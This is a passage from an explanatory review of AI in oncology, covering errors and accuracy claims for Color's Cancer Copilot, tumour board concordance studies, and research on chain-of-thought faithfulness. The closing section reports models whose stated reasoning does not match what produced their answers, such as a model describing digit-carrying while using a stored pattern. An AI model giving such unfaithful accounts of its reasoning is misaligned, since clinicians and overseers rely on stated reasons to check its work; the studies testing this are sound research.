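The other 37 came from badly worded questions. One question was whether the patient had "advanced disease (stage III)", to which the model could also answer "yes" for a patient with stage IV disease. The model could therefore read the record correctly and still send the wrong answer to the rule.

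Of the 125 valid corrections to work-up items, 59 involved dates and 17 were wrong inferences. The researchers attributed the remaining 49 to clinical judgement, meaning that the physician chose to depart from the guideline, but still counted them as Copilot errors. Excluding these 49 lowers the share of items with a system error from 4.2% to 2.6%.

That lower figure may be too generous. In the paper's example of clinical judgement, the Copilot recommended a PET-CT, a whole-body scan, for a woman with breast cancer because it took her kidney failure and enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The physician removed the scan because the cancer had not caused either condition. The recommendation looks more like a misreading of the record than a disagreement with the guideline.

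### A right recommendation with the wrong age

In another breast cancer case, the Copilot recommended a multigene panel. Its summary listed the patient's age as 62, under the age limit of 65, but she was 55. The recommendation was right because both ages are under the limit, though the physician had to correct the summary.

The rule is the most dependable part of this explanation, because the software applied it and anyone can check that a woman with breast cancer who is younger than 65 meets it. The model's answer to the age question is less dependable, but the clinician can compare it with the date of birth in the record. The summary is the least dependable, because a language model wrote it after the software had made the decision.

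The wrong age probably entered at the first stage. Color builds the summaries partly from the reasons the model gives for its answers. If the model calculated that the patient was 62, it would still have answered "yes" to "younger than 65", and a physician checking the answers would have had no reason to change this one. The age could then have passed into the summary. This may explain why date errors were still the largest group at the second stage, after the physician had corrected the answers.

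The explanation may even have been faithful. If the model output "yes" because it had calculated an age of 62, the summary accurately described how the system reached its recommendation, even though it was false about the patient. A faithful explanation still helps a clinician find a wrong fact.

The mistake was harmless here only because the patient was well below the age limit. With the same seven-year error, the Copilot would treat a 60-year-old woman as 67, and the rule would no longer recommend a panel. A similar error occurred at the first stage with another patient. The Copilot answered that she was not younger than 65, although she was 56 at diagnosis. If the physician had not corrected the answer, this rule would not have recommended a panel, and she would have become a missed case unless another rule recommended one.

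A wrong age can cause problems in insurance paperwork as well as in the work-up list. According to OpenAI, the Copilot drafts letters of medical necessity and requests for prior authorisation. If one of these gave a patient's age as 62 but her date of birth made her 55, the insurer might reject a request for a test she was entitled to.

To fix the date errors, Al-Dajani and colleagues propose using conventional code for the calculations, which Color had left to the language model. The code would still need the correct dates as input, and a record may contain several that look like the date of diagnosis.

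### When the rule is wrong, or the facts are

A rule can run correctly and still misstate the guideline it is meant to apply. The Copilot's question is whether the patient is *younger than* 65, whereas ASCO recommends offering *BRCA* testing to patients aged 65 *or younger*. If Color based the question on ASCO's guideline, the rule would wrongly exclude every woman who is 65.

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* checked for mistakes of this kind. The study used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn English guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 rules, and three clinicians compared each rule with the original text. Most of the translations were correct, and invented content was rare. The most common fault was a missing detail. Some rules omitted the word "urgent", and one called for surveillance without specifying that it was for pancreatic cancer.

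The researchers also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients, using a language model to extract the facts. The recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5%, which is too low for use without review. Because the score combines errors in the rules with errors in reading the cases, it doesn't show which were more common.

If a rule leaves out the word "urgent", the omission is hard to notice from one patient's work-up list, because the scan still looks like a sensible recommendation. To catch it, a reviewer has to compare the rule with the guideline, preferably before the software goes into use. Color's experts review its rules this way. Al-Dajani and colleagues do not report how many rules the experts had to correct, but they say that newer models, from GPT-4 Turbo to o1, needed progressively less correction.

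The evidence is better for having software apply the rules once somebody has written them. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system called MedDEx that divides the work in the same way. A language model extracts the facts, rules choose the path through the guideline, and the model writes up the result. They compared MedDEx with systems that used the same guideline and language model but let the model make the decision. In some of these systems, several copies of the model discussed each case.

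On the MEGA-CDP benchmark, MedDEx reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with 83.7% for the best of the other systems. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 92.2% and 75.0%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, however, MedDEx led by less than half a percentage point, because the guideline often allowed more than one of the options and the model still had to pick one. MedDEx needed only 2 calls to the model per case, compared with about 21 for one of the discussion systems.

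The lung cancer results show the limits of this approach. When Lu and colleagues gave MedDEx the correct cancer stage, its treatment plans in English scored 62.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference plans. When it had to work out the stage from the record, the score fell to 55.8. It got the stage exactly right in only 31.9% of cases, though this was better than any competing system using the same model. If the model misses an affected lymph node, the staging rules can produce the wrong stage.

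All three models in these tests were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones would probably extract the facts better. GPT-4o was far stronger than any of them, and its answers in the UCSF study seldom needed correcting. A Copilot built on a current model might do better still. But extracting facts more accurately will not fix a faulty rule, and even a perfect rule has to be given the fact that the patient is 55.

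### What "over 95% accuracy" measures

Color bases its claim of more than 95% accuracy on the work-up items, 95.5% of which the physician left unchanged. This figure, which is 100% minus the override rate, can help a clinic notice when a system gets worse, but it measures accuracy only if the reviewer catches nearly every error.

The review times make that doubtful. In a typical breast cancer run, the physician approved about 89 answers in a median of 5.2 minutes, or 3.5 seconds per answer. For colon cancer, the physician approved 36 answers in 2.3 minutes, or 3.8 seconds each. Reviewing the work-up items took a median of 2.1 minutes for either cancer, which is 8 or 9 seconds per item.

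Nobody can search a medical record in 3.5 seconds. Some answers need no search, such as whether a patient in the breast cancer group has breast cancer, and the physician may have moved quickly through these to leave time for investigating the doubtful ones. Still, the physician must have accepted most answers because they looked right on the screen. If the physician noticed only half of the model's errors, the true rate would be 2.6% of answers, or 1.6 per run. Estimating how many errors reviewers miss requires an experiment with deliberately planted errors.

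The physician was also not a cancer specialist and did not know the patients. This made the test realistic, because Color wants primary care doctors to use the Copilot before the first oncology appointment, but it made the physician a weak reference standard. A doctor who needs the Copilot to know which tests to order is less likely than an oncologist to notice that one is missing from the list. Color, which built the software, also employed the physician and some of the researchers who decided which of the changes were valid.

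Some features of the study make the Copilot look worse than it was. The panel recommendation with the wrong age counted as a changed item, although the patient needed the test. The researchers also found about a dozen mistakes by the physician among the changes to the answers. The share of wrong recommendations could therefore be lower or higher than 4.5%, and it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

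A fairer evaluation would have two oncologists read each record without seeing the Copilot's output and list the tests still missing. Researchers could then separately count the tests the Copilot left out and the unnecessary ones it added.

In *LLMs in healthcare*, Al-Dajani describes how Color's clinicians and outside advisers invented patients for internal testing and wrote down the expected recommendations for each. However, invented records are tidier than real ones and may contain mostly the problems their writers had thought of.

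Al-Dajani also lists reproducibility, meaning the same output from the same record, among the company's requirements. The UCSF study could not measure this because the two runs for each patient used different sets of records. The rules would give the same result each time, but GPT-4o might answer a question differently if it read the same record again.

### The launch claims and what followed

When OpenAI announced the Copilot in 2024, it reported that clinicians using the tool identified four times as many missing laboratory, imaging and pathology results as those without it. OpenAI did not give the underlying numbers, so it is unclear how many missing results the clinicians using the Copilot failed to identify. If clinicians without the Copilot found 1 of 20 missing results, for example, those with it would have found 4 and missed 16. The UCSF study did not test the claim, because it had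 no group of clinicians working without the Copilot.

The claims about time are also hard to assess. In 2024, OpenAI put the average review at 5 minutes. In the UCSF study, the median times for the two stages add up to 4.4 minutes for colon cancer and 7.3 minutes for breast cancer. Later company accounts give longer times. Al-Dajani (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, says the Copilot cuts a two-hour task to 11 minutes, and Sanghvi (2026), in *Color Health receives Newsweek AI Impact award*, says roughly ten minutes.

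The difference of a few minutes hardly matters, since a few long cases can pull an average above the median. The two-hour baseline matters much more, and the UCSF study did not measure it. Al-Dajani and colleagues cite only anecdotal mentions of "hours" by physicians and their teams, and they call their own timings directional because the physician was reviewing old cases. Color Health's product page *AI for Cancer Care* nevertheless advertises a reduction from two hours to ten minutes "with >95% validated accuracy".

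The work also appeared at ASCO's 2025 annual meeting, in an abstract by Mandair, Zack and colleagues, *Augmenting clinician workflow to enable delivery of guideline concordant cancer care*. Seven of the eleven authors in its disclosure list worked for Color, and an eighth held a leadership role there. This is normal for a company's own product, but the abstract is therefore not an independent replication.

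According to OpenAI's announcement, UCSF would begin a targeted rollout of the Copilot after it was evaluated on past cases, and might eventually use it for all new cancer patients. Sanghvi later wrote of working with UCSF to "implement" it, but the published results come from the de-identified records and do not show whether UCSF patients now start treatment sooner.

The second route was Color's own clinic. The company intended to provide AI-generated care plans, overseen by physicians, to more than 200,000 patients in the second half of 2024. It is unclear how many received one. In its advice to employers, Color Health describes a "measured roll-out" to patients with a new diagnosis or an abnormal screening result. On another page, the company says its clinicians are beginning to use the Copilot and it is running pilots with selected health systems.

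By May 2026, AI tools had a larger part in the clinic's work. In *The AI Revolution in Cancer*, Laraki (2026), the company's chief executive, says the tools support a continuous expert review of every cancer patient in Color's care. He says clinicians still review every case but can now serve "orders of magnitude more patients". If so, the time each clinician has for checking becomes critical, because a physician who already spends 3.5 seconds on an answer cannot go much faster and still check it.

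In the same month, Color Health (2026) announced that it was the first virtual clinic to earn certification from ASCO. The certification covers how the clinic delivers care, including its teamwork and patients' access to treatment, but not the Copilot's accuracy. The company also reported a 66% reduction in the time from an abnormal screening result to the start of treatment, which it credited to AI-enabled workflows and reviews by several specialists. In an article published a day later, Laraki wrote that Color has cut the time from screening to treatment "in half". The two figures may measure different things, and neither separates the effect of the software from that of the specialists.

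Color Health's *Color Expands Expert Medical Opinion Services Through Virtual Cancer Clinic* (2026) reports that 95% of patients in its expert opinion service had at least one recommended change in their care. Those recommendations came from a service staffed by specialists, and the announcement does not mention the Copilot, so the figure is separate from the company's accuracy claim. If the figure is typical, many patients have something in their care worth correcting, but it is not evidence that the Copilot would find it.

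## Treatment suggestions compared with tumour board decisions

Once Ruth's work-up is complete, her case goes to the tumour board. Many researchers have given language models the records that a board discussed and compared the models' recommendations with the board's. They usually measure concordance, which here means the share of patients for whom the model and the board chose the same treatment. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* reports that concordance is commonly between 70% and 90%.

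Agreement rates in that range show that models often reach the board's broad decision. They are weaker evidence that a model's advice is good, because some agreement would occur by chance and boards are sometimes wrong. Disagreements also tend to involve the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose.

### Agreement and chance

If a board recommends chemotherapy for nearly everyone, a model that nearly always answers "chemotherapy" will agree with it most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two sides had chosen independently, each keeping its own overall mix of recommendations:

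kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose the board and the model each choose chemotherapy for 90% of patients and surgery for the other 10%. By chance, both would choose chemotherapy for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and surgery for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. This means that 85% agreement is only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

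Decisions by real tumour boards can be nearly as lopsided. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested four models on 107 cases of bile duct, gallbladder and pancreatic cancer from a South Korean hospital. The board had recommended chemotherapy for 77 of them (72%). Each model received each case summary four times, in separate sessions, and had to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests.

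| Model | First answer matched the board | Kappa | Most frequent answer matched the board | Kappa | Later answers that differed from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.434 | 69.3% | 0.335 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 0.369 | 68.0% | 0.306 | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 0.286 | 74.5% | 0.434 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 0.115 | 66.3% | 0.356 | 28.0% |

GPT-4o's first answers matched the tumour board's decisions in 78 cases. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched them in 77, but with a kappa of zero. GPT-4o had a higher kappa because it also identified some of the patients who needed surgery, although it made mistakes in other cases.

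The ranking in the table also depends on which answer the researchers count. GPT-4o comes first if they count each model's first answer, but Gemini 3 Pro does if they count the most frequent one. A clinician who asks only once gets the first answer, and might get a different one by asking again an hour later. ChatGPT-5 also gave inconsistent answers in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, a study of 242 gynaecological cancer cases. Researchers asked it about each case three times on the same day, and its answers were fully consistent in only 37.2% of cases.

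Agreement was higher in a larger study from Başkent University in Ankara, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), which covered 300 patients whose cases the university's board had discussed between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 chose the same one of six treatment categories as the board in 85.0% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.792. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is unclear what a near miss would be here, since surgery, surveillance and chemotherapy have no natural order, but agreement was clearly well above chance.

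MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google that hospitals can run on their own computers, matched the board in 70.3% of cases at its most predictable setting (kappa 0.566) and 73.5% at a more random one (kappa 0.610). The comparison with Gemini was uneven because only Gemini had the National Cancer Institute's colorectal treatment guidelines in its prompt. MedGemma relied on its training because the university's computers could not handle such a long prompt. The study supports giving a model the guidelines, but it cannot show whether Gemini would have outperformed MedGemma without them.

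### The patients an average can hide

At its more predictable setting, MedGemma matched the Ankara board on 70.3% of decisions overall, but agreement differed greatly by treatment. It matched the board on 92.9% of decisions for chemotherapy before or after surgery, but on only 11.1% of decisions for surgery or another procedure.

The clearest example of such a gap comes from a Munich study, *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology* (Mergen, Busch and colleagues, 2026), which gave Llama 3.3 70B the records of 42 people with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer. For each patient, the model had to choose between immediate surgery, palliative treatment and neoadjuvant chemotherapy, which patients receive first in the hope that a surgeon can then remove the tumour. The tumour board had chosen neoadjuvant treatment for seven of the 42.

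The researchers tried four prompts. The first was basic, and the second defined the task and the three options in more detail. For the third, the model reasoned step by step seven times and the researchers took the majority answer. The fourth included 12 solved cases as examples, which left 30 cases for testing. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt | Overall accuracy | Surgery patients identified | Neoadjuvant patients identified | Palliative patients identified |
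|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.7% | 12 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 15 of 23 |
| Detailed | 78.6% | 11 of 12 | 0 of 7 | 22 of 23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 78.6% | 11 of 12 | 0 of 7 | 22 of 23 |
| Solved examples | 56.7% | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 12 of 19 |

With two of the prompts, the model missed all seven patients who needed treatment before surgery. A hospital choosing a prompt by accuracy would pick one of these two. With the detailed prompt, the model assigned two of the seven straight to surgery and the other five to palliative care, although its answer for one of these five seems to have actually been a request for more tests. A patient wrongly assigned to palliative care could lose the only chance of a cure.

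Kappa does not show the problem either. Calculated from the published counts, it is 0.60 for both of the most accurate prompts, on the border of what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. Like accuracy, kappa combines all the patients into one number, and the model did well on the 35 who were not candidates for neoadjuvant treatment.

Adding solved examples to the prompt mostly changed which errors the model made. The model identified all three remaining neoadjuvant patients, but it also put 12 others in that group, six of whom should have gone straight to surgery.

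Llama's explanations suggest where it went wrong, but it gave them only when the researchers asked afterwards, so they may not reflect how it reached its recommendations. One patient's tumour surrounded major blood vessels. Llama wrote that surgeons could not remove it completely and recommended palliative care, while the board planned chemotherapy to see whether surgery might become possible. In another patient, Llama treated unclear spots in the spleen and lung as possible metastases and did not recommend curative treatment.

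With only seven patients, a model that missed them all could still have a true success rate of up to 41%. Models newer than Llama 3.3 may also do better on these cases, although Jo and colleagues found a similar weakness in more recent models, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy. In 17 of their 107 cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision, and none of these 17 was among the 31 patients whose tumours were plainly inoperable. The models had more trouble when an operation was at least conceivable, which is also when a wrong answer could do the most harm.

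Part of that disagreement comes from the scoring. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first step, so they counted a disagreement if a model proposed chemotherapy followed by surgery and the board chose immediate surgery, even though both plans included surgery.

Researchers can avoid hiding such failures by reporting how many patients in each category the model identified. They also need enough patients in the rare categories. If one patient in six needs neoadjuvant treatment, as in Munich, a study would need about 300 patients to include 50 such cases.

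### The board as a reference standard

These studies use the board's decision as the reference standard, which is sensible because several specialists have discussed the patient and their recommendation usually determines the treatment. But a board can overlook a scan or follow a local habit that doctors elsewhere would question. Sometimes two plans are equally reasonable and the board has to pick one. The board may also know that the patient is frailer than the notes suggest or does not want an operation. A model that disagrees with the board may therefore be wrong, but it may also be right or lack information that was not in its prompt.

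A model's rate of agreement with a tumour board is hard to judge without knowing how often a human expert agrees with the same board. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, an independent specialist agreed with the board's decision on radiotherapy for about 90% of 101 patients with brain tumours (kappa 0.72), while ChatGPT-4 agreed in 76% (kappa 0.606). The realistic target was thus about 90% rather than 100%, and ChatGPT-4 fell well short of it.

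*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared both ChatGPT and a tumour board with German guidelines in 30 cases. ChatGPT's majority answer over three runs fully matched the guidelines in 21 of them. Using guidelines rather than the board's decisions as the reference avoids assuming that the board is always right, but it would count a justified exception to the guidelines against the board.

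A study of breast cancer shows how much the expert decisions used as a reference can change with new information. If a patient's tumour has hormone receptors but not HER2, her oncologist may order Oncotype DX, a test that measures how active certain genes are in the tumour. The resulting recurrence score helps the oncologist decide whether she should have chemotherapy followed by endocrine therapy, which blocks the effect of hormones on the cancer, or endocrine therapy alone.

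Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, compared the recommendations of GPT-4o and clinicians before and after this test in 844 patients. Of these, 607 came from routine care in and around Naples and 237 from the multicentre PRO BONO study. The clinicians recorded their recommendations at the time, and GPT-4o gave its own later from the same kind of data.

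| | Routine care | PRO BONO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and clinicians agreed before the test | 68% (kappa 0.381) | 70% (kappa 0.401) |
| GPT-4o and clinicians agreed after the test | 93% (kappa 0.814) | 90% (kappa 0.741) |
| Clinicians kept their first recommendation | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-4o kept its first recommendation | 68% | 60% |

In routine care, the clinicians recommended chemotherapy for 58% of patients before the test and 24% afterwards. They changed their recommendation for 44% of patients. A model that matched all of their first recommendations would have scored 100% for concordance, but they would have disagreed with it for 44% of patients after seeing the test result.

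GPT-4o's first recommendations matched the clinicians' final decisions more often than the clinicians' own first recommendations did. GPT-4o kept its first recommendation for 68% of the routine-care patients, and its final recommendations matched the clinicians' for 93%. Its first recommendation must therefore have matched their final decision for between 61% and 75% of patients, compared with 56% for the clinicians' first recommendations.

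GPT-4o leaned further than the clinicians towards endocrine therapy alone, the more common outcome, so its better result does not mean that it was better at judging individual patients. Since 76% of patients ended up with endocrine therapy alone, a program that recommended it for everybody would have outperformed both GPT-4o and the clinicians. The clinicians had also chosen to order the test, so some may have treated their first recommendation as provisional.

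The agreement after the test is good evidence that GPT-4o can use a recurrence score, but the score itself largely determines the treatment decision, because clinicians interpret it using well-known cut-offs. GPT-4o could not reliably predict the score. When asked to do so for postmenopausal women in routine care, it put 37 of the 98 with a high score in the low group. These counts are printed with the paper's graphs; its abstract gives a lower success rate. A clinic that used the prediction instead of the test could miss many of the women most likely to benefit from chemotherapy.

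### When experts prefer the model

When a model's treatment plan differs from a tumour board's, the model's plan may be the better one. Researchers could check this by asking independent experts to judge both plans or by looking at what happens to the patients.

The best recent evidence from independent experts is *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026). Researchers gave GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model the reports prepared for tumour board meetings on 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. As usual, some findings in the reports were missing or out of order. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the recommendations from 1 to 5, first separately and then by consensus.

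In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board 4.14. In the other 50, the board knew that researchers would compare its decisions with a model's, and GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.79 and the board 4.34. DeepSeek scored about 4.5 in both halves, clearly higher than the board only in the first half.

That result is striking, especially since the graders did not belong to the board. In 2025, two raters in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* had preferred the board's plans to GPT-4o's across 102 patients. The change is probably due in part to better models, though the patients and raters also differed.

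However, the lung study scored the models and the board differently. A model's score was the average of three grades, for its advice on scans, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. GPT-5-Thinking did best on scans and pathology, where a thorough list of further tests is likely to earn full marks. Its average for treatment alone in the second half was 4.46, not far above the board's overall 4.34.

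The graders also disagreed about how good the board's decisions were. Before their discussion, they gave the same grade to only 30.7% of them (kappa 0.17). The paper reports average grades of 4.26 from one grader and 3.30 from the other, although the confidence interval given for the second would fit an average of about 3.7. With either figure, the gap between the two experts grading the same decisions was about as large as the gap between GPT-5-Thinking and the board. The recommendations were unlabelled, but the models wrote in fixed sections and cited guidelines, so the graders could probably recognise the board's note.

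The averages again hide the most serious errors. GPT-5-Thinking received a grade of 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness in 3 of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek in 16. In one of these cases, one model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk. The researchers did not report how many of the board's decisions were equally poor, which a hospital would need to know before concluding that the model was safer than the board.

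The study supports the fairly strong claim that specialists from outside the hospital rated GPT-5-Thinking's written advice highly and seldom found it inadequate. It is weaker evidence that the advice was better than the tumour board's.

Graders who sit on the tumour board may not be impartial about recommendations that differ from its decisions. In the Ankara study, two of the board's senior members rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations as safe and the rest as potentially risky or harmful, and judged 81.7% to be fully in line with the board. The two figures could be close because the board was usually right, or because its members tended to see departures from their own decisions as risky.

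ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study in Hyderabad, India. The tumour board at Basavatarakam Indo-American Cancer Hospital and ChatGPT assessed the same 106 patients in parallel, and experts compared their recommendations. These agreed fully on the main question for 54.7% of patients, partly for 33% and not at all for 12.3%. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement was highest on whether treatment should aim for a cure (1.74) and lower on the choice of drugs (1.40) and further tests (1.39).

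Where ChatGPT's suggestions partly agreed with the board's decisions, the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's for 21 patients and the board's for 14. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten, so it is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's suggestions were better. The researchers used GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the results are hard to attribute to either model. The study still suggests that when the model disagrees with a board over details, it is often not mistaken.

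Patient outcomes would be more convincing than any grade, but each patient received only one plan, usually the board's, so old records cannot show how that patient would have done on the model's. Comparing patients whose treatment matched the model's advice with those whose treatment did not would be unfair, because boards often depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail, and frail patients tend to do worse whatever they receive. A fair test would randomly choose which boards use the model, or which patients it is used for, and then follow survival, side effects and quality of life. None of the studies described here did this.

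### From old records to live meetings

The Ankara, Munich and South Korean studies were retrospective, so the models worked on cases that boards had already decided. Such tests are safe and fairly quick, but researchers tend to leave out patients with incomplete records. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* analysed only 125 of 269 pancreatic cases from one hospital's meetings. If the other 144 were more complicated or less well documented, the model would score lower in everyday use.

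A silent trial comes closer to practice: the model processes current patients' cases as they arrive, but their clinicians do not see its advice. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers that a hospital can install on its own computers.

*LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes HemaGuide, which turns clinical documents into a structured summary and then handles each case according to its type. For a standard case, it follows flow charts based on guidelines. For a patient with a long treatment history, it searches more than 2,000 earlier tumour board discussions for similar patients. If the question concerns a DNA change in the cancer, it interprets the change and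 looks for relevant papers. Finally, it combines what it has found into a recommendation with reasons that a clinician can check.

The agent agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second academic centre and in 82.8% of the 64 consecutive cases in the month-long silent trial. Because the trial cases were not selected, the similar rate suggests that the result does not depend on choosing straightforward cases. In a small simulation, junior doctors using HemaGuide agreed with the board almost as often as senior doctors did.

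The researchers found hallucinations in 2 of the 664 cases they evaluated (0.3%). A recommendation can be unsuitable without containing anything invented, so this figure does not show how many recommendations were right. HemaGuide disagreed with the board in about 112 of 619 cases in the second centre and the silent trial combined.

HemaGuide draws on earlier board discussions, so it can reproduce a board's habits, much as RareDAI could reproduce a hospital's. This makes concordance a less independent test of its advice. The results from the second centre show that it did not merely copy one hospital's habits, though two academic centres may share some. The evidence supports using HemaGuide to prepare cases for experts to discuss. DKFZ's *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers* reports that HemaGuide's developers are preparing a clinical trial, which will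 need to test whether the system improves care.

Some boards already use language models in their meetings. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?*, Matthew Matasar of Rutgers Cancer Institute says his team consults retrieval tools such as OpenEvidence during live discussions.

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues measured the effect of model advice on real decisions for 17 patients at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. Two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, ran on an ordinary laptop, so the patients' data stayed in the hospital. The ethics committee required the board to reach its own decision before seeing the models' advice, and to change it only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This order protects against automation bias, though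 a board that has just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to reopen it.

The board amended one of the 17 recommendations, adding a further examination because Gemma's output had included an incidental finding on a staging scan that nobody had followed up. One patient is far too few to estimate how often this would happen (95% confidence interval 0% to 29%).

Gemma agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of the 17 cases, but its first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 6. Gpt-oss-20b's first choice matched in 7. For another 7 patients, it gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more tests instead, often a PET-CT scan. The models also made some basic errors, such as mistaking a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour.

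Board members considered Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and gpt-oss-20b's in 17%. They thought Gemma's advice could improve the decision in 30% of ratings and gpt-oss-20b's in 23%. Several members rated each case, so these percentages are not shares of patients. Larger models would probably have made fewer mistakes, but many hospitals could not run them on their own computers.

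The study shows that a board can use a model in its meeting without adding much time. Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the usual check of the referral, and discussing the models' output took a few more. The output led to one change, which filled a gap in the patient's work-up of the kind that Color's Copilot looks for and did not alter the choice of cancer treatment.

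## Whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer

A scientist can check a *BRCA2* classification by reading the cited paper, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Many recommendations are harder to check. If a system reports that a patient needs no germline test, a busy surgeon has little besides the stated reasons to judge it by, and will probably assume that those reasons led to the answer.

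Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer by changing something in the question or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. They found that models often leave out what influenced their answers, although some of the tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Two ways for an explanation to fail

An explanation can accurately report what produced a model's answer and still contain a wrong fact. The Cancer Copilot's summary, which gave a false age, may be an example. If a wrong fact decided the answer, correcting it and running the model again should change the answer.

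Suppose that the record of a 58-year-old with breast cancer contains the line "no genetics referral needed". A doctor wrote it before the patient had cancer, and others have copied it from note to note. The model follows that line but explains its answer with a sensible paragraph about her age and family history. Deleting the copied line would change the answer, but correcting a fact in the paragraph would not, because the paragraph did not produce the answer.

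A careful reader can catch the wrong age by checking the record, but cannot detect the copied line's influence if the explanation doesn't mention it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a chain of thought is faithful only if the conclusion depends on its steps and the text discloses every important cause of the conclusion, though not every internal calculation. They also look for sound logic, but accept that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. Of the 35 medical AI papers they examined, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

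Researchers who can look inside a model sometimes see a mismatch directly. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Hospitals cannot inspect closed models this way, so they have to infer what affects the answers by seeing how they change when the inputs change.

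### Hiding the evidence that a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls one of their tests the closest clinical research has come to measuring faithfulness, but notes that the study was small.

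In that test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied the words from the question that supported each one. The researchers then hid the words for one step at a time and asked the question again. If a model cites a baby's silver hair as a reason for its diagnosis but gives the same diagnosis without that clue, the stated reason may not have mattered.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
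|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy with one piece of evidence hidden | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Hiding words in the question changed the answer only about one time in ten, which Afolabi and colleagues see as a sign that models often add their reasons afterwards. But they did not hide steps in the reasoning, and a diagnosis often rests on several clues. The baby in their example has silver hair, repeated bacterial infections and unusual blood cells. When they hid the phrase about recurrent infections, the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for infections. A doctor would have given the same diagnosis, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model's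 stated reasons are unfaithful.

The researchers also conclude that removing a step helped more often than it harmed. That compares percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to lose and only 8 wrong ones to correct. On average, hiding a piece of evidence cost it about five right answers and gained two or three, so its accuracy fell slightly. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models. (The paper's text puts Claude's loss at 1 percentage point, but its results table gives 8, which fits the other figures.)

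### Editing the reasoning itself

A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and have the model continue from the altered version. If the answer depends on the reasoning, deleting or corrupting a step should often change the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning chains of 14 models on medical exam questions. They cut chains short, deleted steps, replaced key words and changed the order. For 11 of the 14 models, these changes moved accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points. For nine of the open models, asking for the answer alone worked about as well as asking for step-by-step reasoning.

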